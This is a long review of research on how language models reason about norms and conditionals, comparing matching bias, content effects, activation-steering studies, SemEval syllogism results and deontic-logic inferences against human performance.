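The next table shows how often three models chose each of the two cards that relate to the second half of a norm. It uses the lamp rule to represent all 20 norms of each pattern, and the correct card is in bold.

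| Norm (zero-shot) | Card | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.3 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on: must enter | enters | 45% | 85% | 90% |
| | **stays out** | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| Lamp on: must not enter | **enters** | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| | stays out | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Lamp not on: must enter | enters | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| | **stays out** | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Lamp not on: must not enter | **enters** | 90% | 100% | 100% |
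| | stays out | 10% | 0% | 5% |

OLMo chose the card named in the rule at least 80% of the time in every pattern, whether or not that card was correct. A model with confirmation bias would have avoided that card when the norm was a prohibition. Averaged over the four patterns, all three models chose the card that could reveal a violation more often than the one that fitted the rule, the opposite of what confirmation bias would produce. Abe and colleagues therefore conclude that matching bias explains the errors better than confirmation bias does.

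Still, high scores on prohibitions do not prove matching bias by themselves. A prohibition names the forbidden act, so a model that applies the rule correctly would choose the same card as one that only matches words. Stronger evidence of matching bias is that the same models often choose the named card when it is wrong.

The evidence for matching is also weaker for the first half of the rule. In the lawyer problem, Gemma 27B and Llama turned the card for a car in front of the building, even though the rule applied only when the car was not there. But on norms overall, Gemma 12B preferred first-half cards that the rule did not name, turning them 55% of the time when they were unnecessary, compared with 10% for unnecessary cards that the rule did name.

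Abe and colleagues mention one exception to matching bias. When reasoning models turned an unnecessary card on descriptive rules, it was more often one that the rule did not name. Qwen3 32B, for example, turned the unnecessary second-half card 33% of the time when the rule did not name it and 18% when it did. Abe and colleagues note that models chose unnecessary cards much less often than necessary ones. But unnecessary cards caused most of the three strongest models' errors on descriptive rules, so matching bias explains little of their gap.

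Even where models prefer the named cards, the reason is uncertain. Stahl and colleagues argue that people do not judge each card separately. When the rule had a "not" before the 3, about ten times as many people chose the A together with the number card that could break the rule, but only about twice as many chose that number card alone. Stahl and colleagues suggest many people were testing the opposite rule, "if A, then 3", and picked the cards that fit it. Ragni and colleagues also found that people choose cards in combination. Choices in the 228 experiments they analyzed were more predictable than in simulations where each card was chosen independently. Abe and colleagues report the rate for each card separately, and we cannot tell from those rates whether a model overlooks the "not" or draws the wrong conclusion from it.

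The wording of the cards may matter too. In the lawyer problem, one card reads "Document not filed", which states the negative outright. In the descriptive problem about musical instruments, the corresponding card reads "Bicycle", so the model has to work out that a bicycle is not an instrument. In Stahl and colleagues' experiments, stating the negative outright reduced matching bias by about a third.

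Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993) found in *Evoking the Permission Schema* that explicit negatives combined with an instruction to look for violations greatly helped people reason about an abstract permission rule, but not about an arbitrary one. If models respond the same way, cards such as "Document not filed" could have made some of the norms easier to reason about.

### Discovering a hidden rule

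Models do show signs of confirmation bias when they have to devise their own tests. The evidence comes from another of Wason's puzzles, published in 1960. Participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they proposed other sets of three numbers to find the rule, which was simply that the numbers increase.

Someone who guesses "the numbers go up by two" and proposes 10, 12, 14 gets a "yes" and learns little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", but would show that the guess is wrong. Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found it. Those six had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

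Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the puzzle for eleven models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 rounds. In every round it gave its best guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and was told whether they fitted the rule. For example, a game could start from −9, 55, −71, which fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3".

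With the basic instructions, the eleven models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. All of them proposed fewer sets that contradicted their guess than sets that fitted it, at ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Models that proposed a higher ratio of contradicting sets tended to find the rule more often.

Both studies tested Qwen3 32B. On Abe and colleagues' card problems, its reasoning version turned the card that could break the rule for all of the norms and 90% of the descriptive rules. In Jhaveri and colleagues' games, only about one in eight of the model's proposals contradicted its current guess.

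The difference probably comes from what the model has to produce. The card task supplies the rule and the possible tests, so the model only has to recognise which tests could reveal a violation. In the number task, it has to make a guess and then think of a case that would disprove it. Checking compliance with a known norm is more like the card task, because the rule is given.

Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the bias. Turning it on raised Qwen3 32B's success from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Instructions psychologists had developed for people were more effective. One was to pick a feature of the previous example and try a set with the opposite feature, and another was to find a second rule covering all the sets that did not fit. Among the six models that reasoned step by step, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Results for the other five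 models were mixed.

Proposing sets that fit a guess can disprove it if the real rule is narrower, as the psychologists Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. For example, if a model guesses "all negative" when the rule is "all end in 1", proposing −2, −4, −6 gets a "no", which shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules were generally broad, but some were narrow, including "all end in 1" and "all cube numbers". The ratio may therefore overstate the bias somewhat.

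### A direct comparison with people

Abe and colleagues did not give their problems to people. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on a wide range of psychological tests, including the selection task and deductive reasoning questions.

| | Selection task: abstract | Selection task: norms | Deductive questions |
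|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 100% | 72% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 appear to have a larger normative advantage than people do, but each selection-task score is based on only three questions. GPT-4o answered one of the three abstract questions correctly and all three questions about norms. The two reasoning models answered every question correctly, so their scores cannot show whether they reason better about norms or abstract logic.

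The sample norm is also the famous drinking-age problem, including the police officer. Any model trained on internet text was probably trained on this problem and its answer. Zhou and colleagues changed names and numbers in three of their other tests to check whether models had memorised the answers, and most scores hardly changed. They did not run this check on the selection task.

The deductive questions are also not a fair comparison for the norm questions. They are 100 multiple-choice items from an existing collection, LogiQA 2.0, and cover several types of argument. GPT-4o scored 100% on norms and 69% on deduction, but the two sets of problems differ in form, length and difficulty, so the gap does not establish that the model reasons better about norms. The human scores come from earlier publications. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with Abe and colleagues' finding but add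 little support to it.

### Rules that nobody can break

Abe and colleagues tested only obligations and prohibitions. They left out permissions, such as "if the lamp is on, the visitor is allowed to enter the room", because no card would need turning. A visitor can stay out while the lamp is on without breaking the rule, and the rule does not forbid entering when the lamp is off.

These are not what Cheng and Holyoak call permissions, which are rules that people can break, such as the drinking-age rule. Under Abe and colleagues' definition, that rule is an obligation because it contains "must".

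Leaving out true permissions kept the answer key consistent but removed a useful check. In all 160 problems, the correct answer is the card that makes the first half of the rule true plus the card that makes the second half false. A model could learn to choose that pair whenever it sees a rule about conduct, without considering whether anyone could break the rule. Permissions would expose this shortcut, because no one can break a permission and the correct answer would be no cards. The sample prompt already allows that answer.

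Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied a single task, and that their results may not extend to other reasoning with conditionals or to future models. They do not identify a cause, which could be how the models are built, their training data or earlier exposure to Wason's puzzle. They describe the gap as a domain-specificity effect, but accuracy scores alone cannot show that different mechanisms are at work, because a single mechanism that works better on sensible than on arbitrary material could produce the same gap.

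## The case that believable content does the work

Abe and colleagues' norms make more sense than their descriptive rules, and according to the second position, this is why models reason better about the norms. On this view, models, like people, reason better when what they know about the world supports the logically correct answer. Norms would then be one case of a general content effect, and obligation itself would add nothing.

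If that is right, the same effect should appear on problems without norms, and norms should lose their advantage once their content stops helping. Most of the evidence concerns the first prediction.

### The same logic with different content

The main source for this position is Lampinen and colleagues' experiment on five models from 2022 and 2023: DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Far stronger models have since replaced all five, so the scores are of historical interest, but later studies still build on the design. The researchers wrote new problems to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers. They also tested 625 people in the UK, then 360 more on the selection task alone, with a 50 pence bonus for a correct answer.

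Each of the experiment's three tasks kept the logic fixed and changed the content. One used *syllogisms*, arguments that draw a conclusion about categories from two premises.

| Task | Content supports the logic | Content conflicts with the logic or gives no help |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a comparison | If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas. | If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are bigger than seas. |
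| Judge a syllogism | All guns are weapons. All weapons are dangerous. So all guns are dangerous. (Valid) | All students read. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays. (Invalid) |
| Selection task | If the clients are skydiving, they must have a parachute. | If the cards have a plural word, they must have a positive emotion. |

Both people and models usually judged the comparisons correctly, and content made no reliable difference to their accuracy. Content mattered much more for syllogisms. People and models did better when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid argument had an unbelievable one, mostly because they tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. Evans and colleagues had already found this in people in 1983, when their participants accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

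Believable content therefore raises accuracy on valid arguments and lowers it on invalid ones, rather than improving reasoning in general. The selection task has no conclusion to believe or doubt, so Lampinen and colleagues compared realistic rules with arbitrary ones. Perhaps a realistic rule draws attention to the right cards much as a believable conclusion makes a model more likely to answer "valid", but this is an analogy between two different measurements.

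### Realistic, arbitrary and nonsense rules

The selection task had 12 rules of each kind. Realistic rules were about things such as driving licences and homework. Arbitrary rules joined unrelated properties of cards, and nonsense rules used made-up words, as in "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope". People and models had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

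People's overall accuracy was not significantly above chance. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The regression estimates imply that about 38% of these slower participants solved the problem with a typical realistic rule and 16% with a typical arbitrary one, compared with 12% and 8% of the faster participants. The faster group scored below chance because they favoured particular wrong pairs.

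All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. The difference was statistically clear for Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the larger basic version of PaLM 2, and borderline for the other two. With so few rules, a single one can noticeably affect the results. Most solvers did well on one arbitrary rule, which linked French words to positive numbers, and the researchers could not explain why.

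This position has trouble explaining the results on nonsense rules. Nobody knows anything about bem or stope, so these rules should be no easier than arbitrary ones. Yet some models did better on them, and the PaLM 2 models sometimes did about as well as on realistic rules. The format may have helped, since the cards explicitly said "more" or "less" of each property, whereas a solver with an arbitrary rule has to notice that "crises" is plural.

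People and models also chose different wrong pairs of cards. People most often chose p and q, the pair that matches the rule, and surprisingly often chose two cards from the same half of the rule, such as p and not-p. Models made both mistakes less often than people did, but they more often paired not-p with q or not-q.

Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to every possible answer, rather than having it write one out, and corrected for answers it rated as probable regardless of the question. Without the correction, the models' mistakes were in some cases closer to human ones, and the larger basic PaLM 2 scored above 75% on all three kinds of rule. Every model that beat chance still did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

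### Sensible rules and norms

These results cannot separate the effect of believable content from that of norms, because nearly all of the realistic rules are norms. One forbids sick employees from working, and another requires people getting married to be adults. The arbitrary rules also contain "must", so that word alone cannot explain the gap. But only the realistic rules came with a sentence about someone who needed to check something, such as a parent or an employer.

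Lampinen and colleagues also tried two altered versions of the realistic rules, which are more informative.

| Version | Example | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Skydivers must have a parachute. | Better than on arbitrary rules |
| Shuffled | Doctors must have a parachute. | Well above chance, and in the PaLM 2 models better than on realistic rules |
| Contradictory | Skydivers must have a wetsuit. | Mostly near chance |

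The contradictory rules impose requirements on people, just as the realistic ones do, but the models lost most of their advantage, as the second position predicts. The wetsuit rule suggests how content interferes. Its cards showed skydiving, mountain biking, a parachute and a wetsuit, and the correct choices were skydiving and the parachute. A model that applied the real requirement, that skydivers wear parachutes, would choose skydiving and the wetsuit. It would score zero on this problem even though it had looked for violations competently.

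The models handled the shuffled rules well, even though a rule such as "doctors need parachutes" is implausible. This counts against the view that believable content explains their performance. A defender of that view can reply that familiar people and objects help even when the rule makes no sense. A defender of the schema account can say that the models recognised the form of a requirement and applied it to a new case, as that account predicts. People did poorly on both altered versions, so the human results do not help to decide between these readings.

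### Copying people or predicting text

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models could learn the content effect from people, whose writing contains bad inferences about unbelievable or meaningless premises. They also suggest that some of the human effect could have the same source, since people learn much of their reasoning from others.

Alternatively, models could acquire the effect because it helps them predict text. Most writing describes familiar, believable situations, so a model that favors believable continuations will usually predict the next word better. People may rely on belief for a similar reason, since it leads to the right conclusion in most situations they meet.

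The evidence does not show which of these accounts is right. The copying account fits the similarities between models and people, but it does not easily explain why models chose different wrong pairs of cards or why some did so well on nonsense rules. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing a model's training data to see whether the effect changes too.

If models copy human reasoning, they should inherit whatever advantage people have on norms, including any that comes from looking for cheaters. If they instead learn what is usually true, their advantage on norms should depend on how well a particular rule matches the world their training text describes.

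### Directions for "valid" and "plausible"

Researchers can tell from accuracy scores that content affects a model's answers, but not how, so some have looked at the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called its *activations*. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction in that space.

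*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, October 2025) applied this idea to ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using 1,280 syllogisms about nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. One valid argument with a false conclusion is "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats."

Without step-by-step reasoning, the largest Qwen2.5 model had the following accuracy.

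| Qwen2.5 32B | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

A believable conclusion raised accuracy by 39 percentage points on valid arguments and lowered it by 31 on invalid ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues average these to get a content effect of 35 points. This effect ranged from 6 to 42 points across the ten models.

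They then located the two concepts inside each model as follows.

1. They asked the model whether each syllogism was valid and recorded its activations just before it answered.
2. They averaged the activations for the arguments that the model called valid, and separately for those that it called invalid. Subtracting the "invalid" average from the "valid" one gives the direction for "valid". They sorted the arguments by the model's own answers, right or wrong, because they wanted to capture what the model treats as valid.
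3. They repeated this with single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", which the model had to label true or false. This gives the direction for "plausible".
4. They added each direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, and counted how many answers changed.
5. They measured how closely the two directions line up, using a number called cosine similarity. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

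In the later layers, shifting the model's activations along the "valid" direction could reverse nearly all of its judgments about validity, and shifting them along the "plausible" direction could do the same for its judgments about truth. Neither shift had much effect in the early layers.

The two directions were also close, with a similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues describe in most detail. For comparison, they computed directions for two other questions, whether a request is harmful and whether one term is broader than another. The similarity of these to the "valid" direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the first two directions are not close simply because both tasks are two-way choices.

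Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity also went with a content effect about 6 points larger, after controlling for whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. All 57 combinations come from the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 57 independent results would.

The most informative experiment pushed a model's activations along the direction for one judgment while the model made the other. Pushing along the "plausible" direction changed its verdicts on validity, and pushing along the "valid" direction changed its verdicts on truth. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three-quarters of the answers in at least one layer. In the smallest Qwen3, it reversed about half.

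Bertolazzi and colleagues also used the overlap to reduce the bias. They took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the true-or-false task, and added one and a half times the difference to a single layer. In Qwen2.5 32B, this cut the content effect from 35 points to 7 and left accuracy at about 82%. They chose the layer where this worked best, so the result doesn't show what a typical layer would give.

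These experiments provide causal evidence, because changing the activations changed the answers. But the overlap between the two directions cannot fully explain the content effect. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect in nine of the ten, often to almost nothing, yet the directions stayed about as close as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this discrepancy to future work.

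Part of the overlap could also be a general signal of agreement just before the answer, because "valid" and "true" both endorse something and neither comparison question requires the model to endorse a claim. The overlap's link with the size of the content effect suggests that agreement is not the whole explanation. A further comparison using a question that does require endorsement, such as whether a sum is correct, would help to settle this.

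Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models conflate validity with truth because most valid arguments in written text also have true premises. Training data rarely includes a valid argument with a false premise, such as one about canines that are cats, so it gives a model little basis for distinguishing the two. This is a more specific version of the idea that content effects come from learning what is usually true.

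### Other evidence from inside models

Models also seem to have some mechanism for processing logical form. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) traced how models solve syllogisms, as summarised in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026). They found a three-stage process that suppresses the term shared by the two premises and passes information on to the conclusion. Other components carry beliefs about the world and contaminate the result. On this account, content effects occur because belief interferes with a logical process that the model does have.

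Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) give content a larger role in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday cause and effect. People and models usually answered correctly that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove. If the soup is on the table instead, the better answer is that it gets colder, but both groups often got this wrong. People averaged 71%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored higher, at 90% and 87%, but their answers were less like people's than those of some weaker models.

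To find out what makes a model's answers human-like, Studdiford and Lupyan changed single words in the problems and identified which neurons (the individual units of the network) responded to specific content and which to the situation's abstract structure. The models had both kinds, but disturbing the content-sensitive neurons reduced the resemblance to people's answers more than disturbing the structure-sensitive ones.

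This supports the claim that people and models share content effects for similar reasons, although the researchers could observe neurons only in the models. But it concerns how closely models resemble people, not how accurate they are. The mechanism that makes a model err as people do may not be the one that makes it succeed on the glove rule.

### Turning concrete arguments into abstract ones

If content interferes with logic, removing the content should help. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (February 2026) tried to remove it inside the model in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They paired each concrete syllogism with an abstract one of the same form, so that "all flowers need water" became "all X need Y", and recorded a model's activations on both. They then trained small additional networks to predict the abstract activations from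 the concrete ones.

The model processes each new argument twice. The small networks use the first pass to make their prediction, and during the second pass the system blends the predicted activations into several middle layers. The model's own parameters don't change, and a user can switch the small networks off.

Maraia and colleagues multiply accuracy by one minus the gap between arguments where belief and logic agree and arguments where they conflict. A model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 20 points would score 72. The table gives averages over six models.

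| Arguments in | Original models | With the additional networks |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

Asking the models to reason step by step brought the English average only to 72.0. Retraining them on syllogisms brought it to 95.9, about as high as the new method did. The small networks were trained only on English, so the gains in other languages suggest that the networks respond to something more general than English wording.

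It is less certain that the networks remove content. During training, each network learned to move a concrete argument's activations towards those of an abstract argument with the same validity, and away from those of one with the opposite validity. Because this training used the correct answers, the networks may have learned to recognise valid arguments. In English, the altered models were 4 to 17% more accurate than the original models were on abstract arguments. Removing content should raise a model's accuracy only to its level on abstract arguments. Maraia and colleagues attribute the excess to reduced noise.

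The method also lowered the altered models' scores on a general knowledge test, with larger losses in factual subjects such as geography than in formal logic. A model usually needs both facts and logic to apply a norm, since it must know what counts as protective clothing as well as how the rule works.

### How small the effect can now get

A competition in 2026 measured the content effect across many systems. SemEval is an annual series of shared tasks in language processing, and its Task 11 asked entrants to separate formal reasoning from content. In the simplest of its four parts, systems judged whether English syllogisms were valid. The organisers ranked the 35 entries by

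score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, explain that accuracy is a percentage and the content effect is in percentage points. Their own system had an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21. Since ln(4.21) is about 1.44, the score is 95.29 / 2.44, or about 39.1. Someone who mistakenly entered the effect as 0.0321 would get about 92. With the correct units, an effect of only 3 points costs a system more than half of its score.

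Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) reached the maximum score of 100 in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash only to rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." An ordinary program then checked whether that form was one of the 24 valid forms out of 256 possible ones. The model never had to judge validity, so its beliefs could not influence the verdict.

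Other entrants also combined language models with logic software. Kartáč and colleagues had a small model translate each argument into logical formulas, then used a theorem prover to check whether it was valid. Akinfaderin and Diallo took a vote among five model-and-prompt pairings and used a logic program only when the vote was three to two. By contrast, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models that were trained on a mix of ordinary language and logical notation and used no logic software.

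| System | Accuracy | Content effect (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash rewrites, fixed rules decide | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Five-way vote, with a logic program for close votes | 94% | 2.9 | 41.9 |
| Small model translates, theorem prover decides | 95% | 3.2 | 39.1 |
| Small models without logic software | n/a | n/a | 27.8 |

The five-way vote's result comes from the 960 practice problems and the other results come from the competition's test, so small differences between them mean little.

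The large gap between 100 and 45.7 comes from four mistakes in 191 arguments. Gemini twice accepted a believable conclusion that did not follow. It also rejected two valid arguments, apparently because of phrases such as "a number of". If it had instead made one mistake in each combination of validity and believability, the score would have been about 96.

Kartáč and colleagues show that chance alone can produce such effects. A system that is 98% accurate and has no bias should still show a content effect of about 2.3 points on a test of this size, because a few mistakes rarely spread evenly. Gemini's effect of 2.1 points is no larger. In this part of the competition, only four entries had an effect that Kartáč and colleagues could distinguish from an unbiased system's.

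The measure also reflects more than belief, because it averages the gap in accuracy between believable and unbelievable arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo report that their logic program alone, working from a language model's description of each argument, had a "content effect" of 26 points, although its accuracy differed by only about 2 points between believable and unbelievable arguments. Nearly all of the effect arose because the program tended to reject valid arguments, whatever they were about.

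Even so, models have clearly improved since GPT-3.5. A fast general-purpose model now judges ordinary English syllogisms with almost no measurable influence from belief, and with help from a simple program it makes no mistakes. Smaller models still struggle. The small model that Kartáč and colleagues tested had 84% accuracy and a content effect of 15 points on practice problems when it judged the arguments directly. It did worse when given the logical formulas instead, with 79% accuracy and an effect of 20 points. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so logical notation alone did not remove the content.

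### No norms inside the models

None of these studies of internal activity used norms. Bertolazzi and colleagues, Maraia and colleagues, and the work on the three-stage process used syllogisms about categories, while Studdiford and Lupyan used everyday cause and effect. The competition also used syllogisms. Researchers have therefore shown that beliefs can interfere with judgments of validity inside a model, but not that this interference makes norms easier than other rules.

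It is unclear how the finding would apply to norms, because the "plausible" direction comes from statements that are true or false, whereas a norm such as the glove rule is sensible or pointless. A direct test would be to look for a direction that separates sensible norms from pointless ones, then check whether shifting a model's activations along it changes which cards it turns over.

The competition's best method would also be hard to apply to reasoning about obligation, because it depends on an agreed list of valid forms for "all", "some" and "no", and there is no equally settled list for obligation.

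Results from one model also suggest that the two effects may differ. When Qwen3 14B reasoned step by step, Bertolazzi and colleagues measured a content effect of less than 2 points on syllogisms. In Abe and colleagues' card experiment, the same model had a gap of 45 points between norms and descriptive rules, or about 16 if extra cards do not count as errors. The comparison is rough because the model got nearly every syllogism right, which left little room for a content effect. But if sensitivity to believable content produced both effects, one would expect a model that shows almost none of it on syllogisms to have a smaller gap on the card task.

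The most direct support for this position on norms is still that models scored low on contradictory rules, such as the one about wetsuits, but those models are several years old. Stronger evidence requires problems that vary how believable a norm is while keeping it a norm, as Ozeki and colleagues' problems do.

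## The case that norms give no general advantage

The main evidence for this position is Ozeki and colleagues' 2025 experiment, which compares norms with sensible statements about what is certain or possible (epistemic problems) rather than with arbitrary rules. Which kind of problem was easier depended on the task. When GPT-4o had to draw a conclusion from one premise without worked examples, it scored 84.2% on norms and 93.8% on epistemic problems. With two premises, it did better on norms, scoring 78.3% compared with 62.9%.

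How much these gaps mean depends on which answers the researchers counted as correct, and the correct answer is disputed for some arguments about obligation.

### The logic of obligation and permission

Logicians write OA for "it is obligatory to do A" and PA for "it is permitted to do A". In standard deontic logic, each can be defined in terms of the other, because an act is permitted exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from it. The possibilities form the deontic square. Here A stands for attending a meeting.

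| Status | Symbols | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Attending is obligatory | OA | not P(not A): staying away is not permitted |
| Attending is permitted | PA | not O(not A): there is no obligation to stay away |
| Attending is forbidden | not PA | O(not A): there is an obligation to stay away |
| Attending is not obligatory | not OA | P(not A): staying away is permitted |

Whatever is obligatory is permitted (OA, so PA), and whatever is forbidden is not obligatory (not PA, so not OA). These two inferences are contrapositives, so anyone who accepts one is committed to the other.

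Logicians usually explain the symbols by imagining all the situations in which everyone meets every requirement. OA means that A happens in all of these acceptable situations, and PA means that it happens in at least one. Standard deontic logic assumes that at least one acceptable situation exists, so OA implies PA. This assumption rules out requirements that nobody could meet together. The logic does not assume that the real situation is acceptable, because people break rules.

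Standard deontic logic and ordinary judgment differ on some arguments containing "or". One example is Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross drew attention to in 1941. It is the argument that you must post a letter, so you must post it or burn it. The argument is valid in standard deontic logic because if you post the letter in every acceptable situation, then you post it or burn it in every acceptable situation. Most people would reject it, because the conclusion sounds as if burning the letter would be good enough.

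Free choice permission is the opposite case. People who are told that they may eat an apple or a banana conclude that they may eat an apple. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow this inference, because the premise requires only one acceptable situation in which they eat either fruit, and that fruit could be the banana.

Simply adding free choice to standard deontic logic would make any permission imply every other permission. The logic already allows the step from "you may sing" to "you may sing or dance", and free choice would then allow the step to "you may dance".

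### One premise and two premises

Ozeki and colleagues wrote templates for 11 patterns of single-premise argument about norms and 8 about certainty and possibility. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to fill in the content, then corrected the results by hand. This produced 640 problems about norms and 480 about certainty and possibility.

The two-premise task used the four inferences from a conditional, each in an "all" version and an "if" version. It had 480 problems of each kind. Both tasks were to determine whether the conclusion followed, so random guessing would be right half the time.

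The five models all date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The table gives their scores without worked examples.

| Model | One premise: norms | One premise: epistemic | Two premises: norms | Two premises: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 93.8% | 78.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 84.8% | 69.6% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8% | 91.7% | 71.0% | n/a |
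| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 76.0% | 56.3% | 57.1% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 75.6% | 75.2% |

The 71.0% for Llama 70B is a correction to the published table, which gives the two Llama models identical scores on all six two-premise measurements, almost certainly because of a copying error. A separate breakdown by content averages 56.3% for the 8B model, matching the table, but 71.0% for the 70B model. The 70B model's epistemic score can't be reliably recovered, because the detailed results repeat the same numbers for all three kinds of prompt.

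With one premise, all five models did worse on norms. With two premises, only the two GPT models did clearly better on norms, and the differences for Phi-4 and the smaller Llama were under one percentage point.

Ozeki and colleagues say that the models differ from people, who tend to find norms easier than epistemic reasoning, but they did not give their problems to people. Much of the psychological evidence compares norms with arbitrary or everyday rules, not with epistemic reasoning, so people might also do no better on norms in this test.

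### Disputed patterns on one side only

The comparison of one-premise inferences is uneven because three of the 11 norm patterns have no epistemic counterpart: Ross's paradox, free choice, and the reverse of free choice, such as "you may learn to sing, so you may learn to sing or dance". On all three, ordinary judgment conflicts with standard deontic logic, and the answer key follows ordinary judgment, counting free choice as valid and the other two as invalid.

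These patterns make up 160 of the 640 norm problems, so a model that applied standard deontic logic perfectly would score 75% on the norm problems and 100% on the epistemic ones.

Ozeki and colleagues report accuracy for each pattern, so one can recalculate the scores using only the eight patterns that both sets share.

| Model | Published gap (norms minus epistemic) | Norms, shared patterns | Epistemic, shared patterns | Gap on shared patterns |
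|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −9.5 points | 90.6% | 93.8% | −3.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.4 | 87.1% | 84.8% | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −12.9 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.7 | 73.5% | 76.0% | −2.5 |
| Phi-4 | −9.6 | 83.1% | 92.1% | −9.0 |

Correcting for the disputed patterns shrinks the average disadvantage for norms from 8.2 points to 2.5, so those patterns account for most of the published gap. Only Phi-4 still has a large gap. The corrected results don't show a general advantage for norms either, since GPT-4o-mini was the only model that did better on them.

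Results for four older models also suggest that norms give no general advantage. They come from an earlier Japanese-language paper by the same team, 小関, 安東 and colleagues (2025), *大規模言語モデルの規範的推論能力の評価*, which used the same single-premise problems. On the shared patterns, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the medium-sized Phi-3 did 4 to 14 points worse on norms, while the smallest Phi-3 did 4 points better.

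Epistemic versions of the disputed patterns would have made the comparison fairer. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on one of them, the "free choice" inference from "John might clean his room or go to the lecture" to "John might clean his room, and he might go to the lecture." This inference is invalid in standard logic, but many models accepted it, so a readiness to accept free choice is not specific to norms.

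On the disputed patterns, GPT-4o accepted free choice in 90% of problems, its reverse in 43% and Ross's inference in 60%. The first two figures correct for column headings that appear to be swapped in the later paper's detailed results. 小関 and colleagues list the same scores under the opposite headings, which also fit the later paper's text.

Llama 70B accepted both free choice and its reverse every time. Together, they let us derive any permission from any other. The reverse leads from "you may read this file" to "you may read or delete this file", and free choice leads from there to "you may delete this file". Nobody asked the model to combine the two steps, so we don't know whether it would have drawn that conclusion.

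### Obligatory but not permitted

The hardest of the shared patterns was the step from "obligatory" to "permitted". Most models often rejected it, even though they usually accepted its contrapositive.

| Share accepted | Obligatory, so permitted | Not permitted, so not obligatory | Certain, so possible | Not possible, so not certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 82% | 62% | 55% |
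| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 87% | 40% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 68% | 93% | 93% | 67% |

A different view of norms can't justify this combination. Someone who thinks obligations can conflict might deny that whatever is obligatory is permitted, since a person who has promised to be in two places at once must break one of the promises. But anyone who denies this should also reject the contrapositive, that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to rejecting both, accepting the two inferences 37% and 33% of the time.

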